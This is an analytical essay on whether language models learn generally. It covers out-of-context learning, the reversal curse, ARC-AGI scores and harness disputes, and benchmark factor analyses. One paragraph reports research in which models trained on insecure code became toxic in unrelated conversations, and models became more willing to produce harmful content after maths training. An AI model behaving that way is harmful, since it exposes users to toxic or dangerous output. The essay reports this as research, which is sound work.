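A model can also learn something that no single training document contained. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. Each example gave one input and one output, for instance that a certain function turns 19 into 6. They then asked the model to define the functions, without giving it examples in the prompt or letting it reason in writing first. It correctly defined most of the simpler ones, such as "divide by 3 and round down", but struggled with more complex ones.

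In another experiment, the training data contained only distances between known cities and cities given code names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded ones. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the food there.

No training example contained these answers, so the model can't have simply retrieved them. But it needed around 5,000 examples for each city or function, while a person could guess "add 14" from two or three. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and the AI researcher Abram Demski, Demski takes the result as evidence that models are at least a little creative. Tsvi objects that the model only attached a new name to a concept it already had, such as Paris. His objection seems right about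 Paris but less decisive about the functions, because although the model already knew how to add, it also learned functions as unusual as "add 883".

Narrow training can also have much wider effects than its designers intended. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes giving toxic replies. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. This is strong evidence against the view that a model's skills are isolated from one another, but it shows a change in behaviour, which can spread widely without any gain in capability. In a related result, Ren and colleagues found that their models became more willing to produce harmful content after practising only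 mathematics.

By contrast, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed the film, the model was no more likely to give her name than a random one. One would expect anyone who had learned the sentence to be able to answer.

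The failure occurs when a model has to recall the sentence from training. With the sentence in its input, a model can easily say who directed the film. Treutlein and colleagues' models could even give the input of a function for a stated output, although they had only seen inputs first. The researchers suggest that the models could do this because they already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas nothing they knew connects an invented film with an invented director.

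How a model is trained also affects the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama, which is trained only to predict the next token, scored 0% on one reversal task, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly reduced the problem. They also note that more ordinary text won't remove it, because many rare facts appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

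The reversal failure is good evidence that models trained on next-token prediction store an isolated fact in a narrower form than people do. It does little to show that models can't generalise, because the same kind of model can reverse a relation stated in its prompt, and a change in training largely fixes the problem.

### What each skill costs in data

A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the model learned dozens of subjects that no ten-year-old knows, while the child also learned from sight, touch and other people's reactions. The child also began with a brain shaped by evolution, and so may have much larger priors, in Chollet's terms. Even so, few researchers doubt that people learn most things from far fewer examples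 than language models do.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng writes that text from the public web gave models much broader knowledge than earlier AI systems had. Developers have now used nearly all of that text, so they often improve a model one area at a time. To make it better at a particular programming language or a narrow part of medicine, they find or generate relevant text, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated websites for it to practise on. Ng notes that a typical person has read and practised far less, yet can adapt to a far wider range of tasks.

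The laborious preparation is not strong evidence of poor generalisation by itself. A company would collect examples of the work it wanted done even if its model generalised well, just as a hospital trains doctors who are already good learners. The comparison with people is stronger evidence because it concerns how much practice people and models need. Ng thinks that models generalise to a limited degree and that piecemeal improvement will continue to bring rapid progress.

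Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains the gap in terms of crystallised and fluid ability. He thinks that models make up for weaker fluid ability with very broad knowledge and good methods for particular kinds of problem. In people, the two tend to go together, because nobody has the time or memory to learn everything by brute force, so those who know a great deal usually learn quickly. A model can train for much longer and remember much more. If we assume that a model that answers like an expert also learns like one, we will overestimate it. Greenblatt also thinks that models are better at adapting within a short task than at learning over a long one.

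Others reply that the gap reflects what models have trained on. Most of the problems in later training are fairly short, so a model that has to run a project for several days has had no training on anything like it. Similarly, students who have only written short essays often struggle with their first long one.

This reply explains why models do worse at long tasks, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. A student who has only done day-long projects would probably struggle at first with a year-long one, then learn how to manage it while doing it. If a model needs thousands of practice projects to learn the same skill, it learns less efficiently than the student, even if enough practice would bring it to the student's level.

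Demski doubts that this need for data is fundamental. In his debate with Tsvi, he agrees that current models need far more data than people but says he changed his mind about why because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Researchers have reached roughly the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the network's design and repeating the same text more times. Demski adds that larger models generally learn more from the same data, so some of the gap might close as models grow. Ren and colleagues also found that repetition helped. With the same amount of training, a model trained on 2,500 solutions eight times scored 61.7% on competition mathematics, while one trained on 20,000 solutions once scored 48.0%.

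The BabyLM results show that a transformer can learn fluent English from roughly as much language as a ten-year-old has heard, so fluency doesn't require trillions of tokens. Tsvi is unimpressed by these results because GPT-2 is far less capable than today's models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and often lost track of its subject within a few paragraphs, whereas a ten-year-old can follow the rules of a new game after one explanation.

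## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI, a series of tests, is the best-known attempt to measure whether an AI system can learn something new from very little experience, as a child does with a game. Chollet published the first version in 2019, in the paper that set out his measure of intelligence. He and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the tests and runs competitions on them. Each task has its own hidden rule and needs no specialist knowledge, so in principle a solver has to learn the rule on the spot.

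### From coloured grids to games

A puzzle in the first version consists of a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the "before" grids show green lines on a black background. In the "after" grids, every black area that the green lines enclose has turned yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and must produce its "after" grid with every square correct.

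The second version, from 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with about 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, describes a study in which at least one volunteer solved each puzzle in the second version without training. This does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

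The third version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. One game, cd82, shows a picture in the top left and a container of paint. One button turns the container and another pours the paint. To win, the player must reproduce the picture by lining up the container correctly before pouring. But nobody tells the player what the buttons do, or even that the picture should be copied. The player has to press buttons to see what happens, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

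ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the members of the public who set the standard for these games. They were paid for 90-minute sessions and got no instructions either. ARC Prize kept only games that people could solve without training, 135 in all.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A model's score on the third version depends on how few actions it needs as well as on whether it wins. For each level, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the rule is

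level score = (actions by the human baseline ÷ actions by the model)²

up to a maximum of 1. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person finished a level in 10 actions and the model took 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the model scores 0.01, or 1%. If the model took 20 actions, it would score 25%. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error very costly, so a program that pressed buttons until something worked could finish many levels and still score close to zero.

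Each action shows the player one more thing about the game, so the number of actions roughly measures experience. That makes the score much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than an ordinary percentage of correct answers is. However, his formula also penalizes a system for prior knowledge, and the score for these games doesn't.

The scores are easy to misread because a model can lose points either by failing levels or by using more actions than the baseline player. A model that solved every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score 7.8%. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got that score, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took it to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. Similarly, a model could score 63% by failing more than a third of the levels, or by solving all of them with about a quarter more actions than the baseline.

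### From near zero to saturation

In the first competition, in 2020, 913 teams entered, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through possible programs. Language models on their own scored close to zero for several years. ARC Prize (2024) announced that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. By the end of 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had scored above 90%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

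Models reached high scores on the second version sooner than on the first. When it came out in the spring of 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. The best competition entry that year reached 24%. That December, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that repeatedly revised its own answers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions.

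Scores on the third version rose from almost zero to perfect in under nine months. The table gives scores in percent. The first column comes from runs with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software it puts around every model. The second column comes from runs with settings that the model's developer provides.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of the models tested at launch | Below 1 | – |
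| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The December scores are among the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarised. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, while Fable 5.2 had the best score under the standard harness.

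ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competitions on the same day. The competitions are for systems that run without internet access, and the winners publish their code. On the second version, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the main prize, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. According to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, she also came second on the third version, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner, Tufa Labs, which scored 72.56%.

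### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in September using the same weights. The two runs differed in how much the model could remember from one action to the next.

Under the standard harness, only the notes a model chooses to write carry over to its next action. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions. When the conversation grows too long, it also condenses the older material so the model can keep using it, a process called compaction.

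The dispute began in the summer with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI researchers wrote that the model "didn't appear too bright" when they looked at its attempts. They found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, its own run scored 38.3% instead of 7.8%. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that it used one standardised method, without any company's special settings, to keep its comparisons fair.

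The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet then ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, provided that the company reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score side by side.

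Custom harnesses are excluded because the person who builds one may do the learning for the model. The Decoder describes a model with a hand-built harness that scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness must have contained much of the solution to the first game. A high score obtained that way reflects the builders' ability to learn much more than the model's.

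Chollet's line is clear at the extremes but less clear in the middle. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 paper competition for a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. A searchable memory contains no knowledge of any particular game, but researchers who develop one for these games are still building for the benchmark. Nvidia also made a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

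Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different set-ups, though many reports compared them. TNW points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. One could equally compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3%, although OpenAI produced the 38.3% figure itself. The improvement is very large in both comparisons.

The detailed results suggest that Astra mainly lacked memory under the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model may reason before it acts. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range, and was still 96.7% when reasoning effort was set to none. That last run can have had little hidden reasoning to keep, so the adapter's advantage probably came mainly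 from keeping a fuller record of earlier moves. Where Astra solved a game under both set-ups at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same help, but the adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The people who set the baseline could remember what they had just been thinking and didn't have to start each move from a page of notes. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't have done the learning for the model. But the gap between the two scores does show that Astra was much worse at choosing what to write down than at using what it had seen. That weakness matters for work that lasts longer than a session, where notes are often all that a model keeps.

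### How the failures changed

In May 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, including the reasoning the models wrote down as they played. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but couldn't fit its observations together. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one button turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first to copy the picture. In another game, it found the right way to turn and place objects by step 23, but then pursued the wrong target and started tracking a progress bar that did not exist.

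The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 guessed, based only on a loose visual resemblance, that one game might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The game was actually about combinations of keys, so the model wasted its actions on the wrong theory.

This is good evidence of narrow competence. A system that relies on its training material tends to interpret an unfamiliar game as the most similar thing it knows. People do this too, but a person who tries to move the paddle and sees that no paddle moves usually gives up that interpretation quickly.

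The two models failed in different ways, however. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Opus settled too soon on a confident but mistaken theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and couldn't settle on any. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect but then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations. It therefore lacked the ability to test the right idea and act on it.

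Four months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where those models had failed. ARC Prize reports that it built compact models of unfamiliar games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that, with the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average. Pressing buttons at random or treating every game as Breakout could not produce these results.

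### Whether the labs trained for the test

The main doubt about these results is that AI companies may have trained their models on games of the same kind. ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden and verifies only scores from hidden tasks, which prevents a model from memorising solutions. But a company could still study the 25 games that ARC Prize made public in March, build thousands of others like them and use those for reinforcement learning. The companies had over five months to do so before Astra's result. They also had a motive, since the scores attract attention, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* featured the near-perfect score prominently at the model's launch. Such training would weaken the evidence much as contamination does, because a system without general ability could then score well too.

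Some models appear to have trained on earlier versions. Models receive an ARC puzzle as a grid of digits that stand for colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that some models named the correct colours although the prompt had not mentioned them. It is hard to see how a model could do this unless its training material included ARC puzzles. Companies have also worked on the tests deliberately. In 2024, ARC Prize said that several large labs had started internal efforts to tackle ARC-AGI, and that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on it.

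Much simpler systems can solve some of the puzzles without general ability. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on a public set of the same puzzles, taking 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Neither system is a general learner, so a score of 30% on the second version was weak evidence of general ability, even when it was a record.

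Astra's results on other tests also give some support to the doubt. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, it scored 61, the same as the OpenAI model it replaced, and it got worse at some tasks, including reasoning over long inputs. If its ability to learn had risen as sharply as its ARC-AGI-3 score, one would expect at least some sign of that in a broad index. But the index may mostly measure things that fast learning doesn't help with, and Astra did improve at long office tasks.

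On the other side, OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Training on grid games wouldn't explain this result, because the game is entirely different from ARC Prize's. But the first *Slay the Spire* was very popular, and a model could have read a great deal about how to play it. A person who had studied the first game for years would also do well at the second.

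The evidence doesn't show how much training of this kind Astra had. Even if it had a lot, the hidden games have their own rules, which Astra still had to work out as it played. Similarly, Kirsch and colleagues' small transformers could learn new scrambles after training on thousands of scrambled picture tasks. So Astra can't just be reusing stored solutions. It learns new games of this type from very few observations, more efficiently than most people do. It's still uncertain whether this ability extends to tasks that look nothing like a small game on a grid. The strongest evidence would come from an unpublished test in another format, written by people with no connection to ARC Prize.

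### Choosing tasks because models fail them

A low score on such tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because of how researchers choose the tasks. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, treats people as the only proven example of general intelligence and looks for problems that people can solve and AI cannot. This is a sensible way to find out what models lack. But if designers search through many kinds of task and keep one that every model fails, the failure is unsurprising, because they could find such a task for almost any system that is weaker than people at something, whether or not it learns generally.

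*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 365 original problems and 1,095 variants that need only school-level knowledge. In one problem, five strangers line up by age, and the solver must use fifteen clues about their clothes, shoes and home countries to find every possible age for one stranger. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 62.8% right, although models of that generation did almost perfectly on many tests of mathematics and physics. The researchers concluded that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject.

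That conclusion may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers had removed problems that top models could easily solve, and nobody had done the same to the older mathematics tests. A test on which models score 95% would also make them look weak if someone kept mostly the questions they get wrong. The models also date from early 2026 or before. The more useful finding is that they did worst at choosing the best strategy and at following rules that conflict with common sense. Those weaknesses would matter for learning an unfamiliar task, since its rules may well be strange.

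How quickly models overcome a failure is more informative than the failure itself. In March, models scored below 1% on the third version. Within nine months, models from three companies had scored about 50% or more under the standard harness. If the low scores had reflected a permanent limit of language models, further training should not have removed it. Critics who concluded from the March scores that language models can't explore and adapt were wrong about language models as a class, though they may have been right about the models available then.

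### What saturation leaves open

ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do, but said that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI is still lacking. ARC Prize's reason, Buntz reports, is that the games are bounded and deterministic. Bounded means there are only so many things to try, and deterministic means the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player often needs to try something only once. A shopkeeper who raises her prices and sells less the next week has neither advantage. The cause might have been the price, the weather or a rival's sale, and she can't rerun the week to find out.

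This caution contrasts with a claim that Push to Talk quotes from before the test was solved, that one could be very confident AGI had not arrived as long as the test remained unsolved. Together, the two statements mean that failure would have counted strongly against AGI, while success counts only weakly in its favour. This follows from ARC Prize's own definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. One clear exception is enough to show that a system lacks this ability, but no single test can establish that it has it.

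But a system can be a general learner in a useful sense without meeting such a strict definition, just as a person who never learns to swim can still learn most other things. The early failures were only moderate evidence against this weaker claim, and some of what looked like an inability to learn turned out to be lost memory. The later success is moderate evidence for the claim, and would be stronger evidence if we knew what the models had been trained on.

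ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The organisers think that AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and cite recent mathematical proofs as examples. Deciding what to work on may be a separate ability. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to do research of their own. The agents reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers competently enough, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results.

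Results on a test of invention will be harder to compare with human ability. Untrained members of the public could solve every task in the first three versions, which made a model's failure striking. Most people have few original ideas in a 90-minute session, so if a model produces none, it will be less clear what ability the model lacks.

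## Correlations across tasks

No single test can establish that a model learns generally, so some researchers compare results across many tests. Models that do well at mathematics usually also do well at coding and science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks on different subjects (0.68) as for benchmarks on the same subject (0.79).

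If a model had to learn each skill separately, its rank in mathematics might not predict its rank in coding well. Psychologists reason similarly about people. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general intelligence, or g.

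### From a table of scores to a factor

Suppose four models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.8 with both law and coding scores, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Principal component analysis rescales each test to have a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, and the best weights here are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for law and coding. The weighted sum has a variance of 2.47, so this one number accounts for 2.47 ÷ 3, or 82%, of the total variance. Factor analysis is similar, but it first excludes the part of each score that is specific to one test.

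If all pairs of k tests have the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 67% of the variance with three tests but 54% with twelve. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore not directly comparable. The first component explains some of the variance even when the scores are pure noise. To check for this, researchers shuffle the scores within each test many times and see how large the first component gets by chance.

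### One factor, or nearly one

Ilić and Gignac had the largest sample. They took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut these to 591 because many were slight variations on one another. The models had taken 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the general factor explained about 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns.

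Other early studies grouped abilities differently. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog takes the conflicting results as a sign that the tests covered too few kinds of ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) describes a 2024 study with a more practical aim, in which Ruan and colleagues reduced benchmark scores to a few components and used those to predict how models would do on other tasks.

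More recent work has mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a first component that explained about half the variance, with a positive weight on every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second component was only about as large as chance might produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five all came from OpenAI. Epoch filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the general component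 look somewhat stronger than it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%.

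A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models don't need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs.

The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI says it combines 41 benchmarks. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had just changed its statistical method to also estimate how certain a ranking is. Epoch gave Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability for Claude Fable 5.1.

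For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained about 81% of the variation in models' results. It also predicted the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

But the index can't show that models have one general ability, because its method assumes that one number is enough. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is not really true and that they made it for simplicity. Their prediction errors show where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing real software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its field.

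### Whether the factor is weakening

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the general factor has already peaked. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

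Part of that figure is due to time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample from 2023 to 2025 will show strong correlations whatever the reason for the progress. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance. Models that scored well for their date on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others.

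He then analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 every developer improved models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, so all abilities rose together. Then developers began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, some concentrated on code, and models increasingly used tools such as search engines for part of the work.

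This may well be what happened, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. In Krakauer's check with seven models and four benchmarks, shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure much more often. Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm a second factor in the last period. Correlations also fall when the models in a sample are close in ability, or when they are all near the top of a test, because the remaining differences are mostly noise. When Krakauer added models in order of release and kept the earlier ones in the sample, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

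He also argues that specialised abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed. When he removed it from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. However, arithmetic alone would give nearly the same average. The benchmarks had almost equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high remaining score on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. For five tests with equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average correlation is always −0.25.

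### Lookup tables with a general factor

Even a very strong factor would not show that any of the models learns generally. Suppose four companies sell lookup tables, each of which stores answers to a list of questions and can answer no others. Companies with more money buy more questions in every subject. These are the tables' scores on three tests, in percent.

| Table | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
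|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Desk | 30 | 28 | 35 |
| Library | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Warehouse | 90 | 88 | 92 |

All three correlations are above 0.97, and the first component explains 99% of the variance, a stronger general factor than anyone has found in language models or people. The factor measures how much each company spent. None of the tables can learn anything, and adding a thousand new law questions to one would not improve its mathematics score.

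General learners can also have scores that correlate negatively across tasks. If three equally quick students spent a year studying law, medicine and engineering respectively, each would do well on one exam and badly on the other two. A factor describes how members of a group differ from one another, and it can be strong or absent regardless of how any one member learns.

Developers of language models have behaved much like the table companies. Larger developers generally use more text, more computing power and more graded problems across many subjects at once. Much of their training text also overlaps. A strong general factor is therefore likely whether models are general learners or collections of narrow competences, so finding one is weak evidence for either view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The factor does show that today's models are broad. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was better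 than any person at the board game Go and could do nothing else. A group of such systems would not produce a general factor.

Epoch's essay describes the same two possibilities as "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The essay takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, progress could still be fast and broad, but only as long as developers keep funding each improvement.

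Psychologists have had a similar argument for over a century. Charles Spearman discovered the pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the pattern would also appear if each test drew on many small, separate abilities, because different tests would share some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a cause.

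### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

The argument from correlations also depends on benchmarks with different names measuring different things. This is a matter of what psychologists call construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that all 10 benchmarks in its analysis were closely tied to the one factor, and concluded that many of them measure the same thing. If so, high scores on all 10 are more like one result repeated with small changes than 10 separate successes.

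The names can be misleading too. Ilić and Gignac count the HellaSwag benchmark as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One question describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and asks which of four sentences most plausibly comes next. Pretraining teaches almost exactly this, so for a language model the task is probably closer to practised skill. They also classify a school arithmetic test as fluid reasoning, whereas Krakauer groups the same test under carrying out routine procedures, as opposed to reasoning.

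Kearns argues that the general factor is misnamed, because in his analysis of public leaderboard results the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. He built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and those capabilities, plus some measurement error, produce its scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted results on new benchmarks better than a method based on Ruan's.

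This improves the measurement, but it doesn't settle whether the models share a general ability. Larger models might score higher because they store more, like the Warehouse table, or because they learn better from the same data. If they learn better, correcting for size removes some of the ability the researchers want to find.

Some benchmarks have more basic problems. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had reviewed another eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

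### Separating shared ability from shared investment

Epoch's essay suggests testing models on an unusual task their developers could not have prepared for, then checking whether the scores correlate with the general dimension. Lookup tables would all score zero on such a test, so a strong correlation would be good evidence for a shared ability. As with other tests of unfamiliar tasks, though, outsiders rarely know what is unfamiliar to a model.

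A developer could avoid this problem by deciding at random, or by a fixed plan, which subjects to invest in. Suppose it makes eight copies of one pretrained model and gives them extra training in mathematics, law and coding, using each of the eight possible combinations once. Extra training in a subject adds 20 points to the score in that subject. If the skills are separate, it adds nothing to the other scores, so the correlations between subjects are zero and the first component explains 33% of the variance, the lowest possible share for three tests. If training in each subject also adds 5 points in each of the other two, the correlations rise to 0.5 and the share to 67%. The developer's choice of subjects can't create these correlations, because extra training in one subject is unrelated to extra training in the others.

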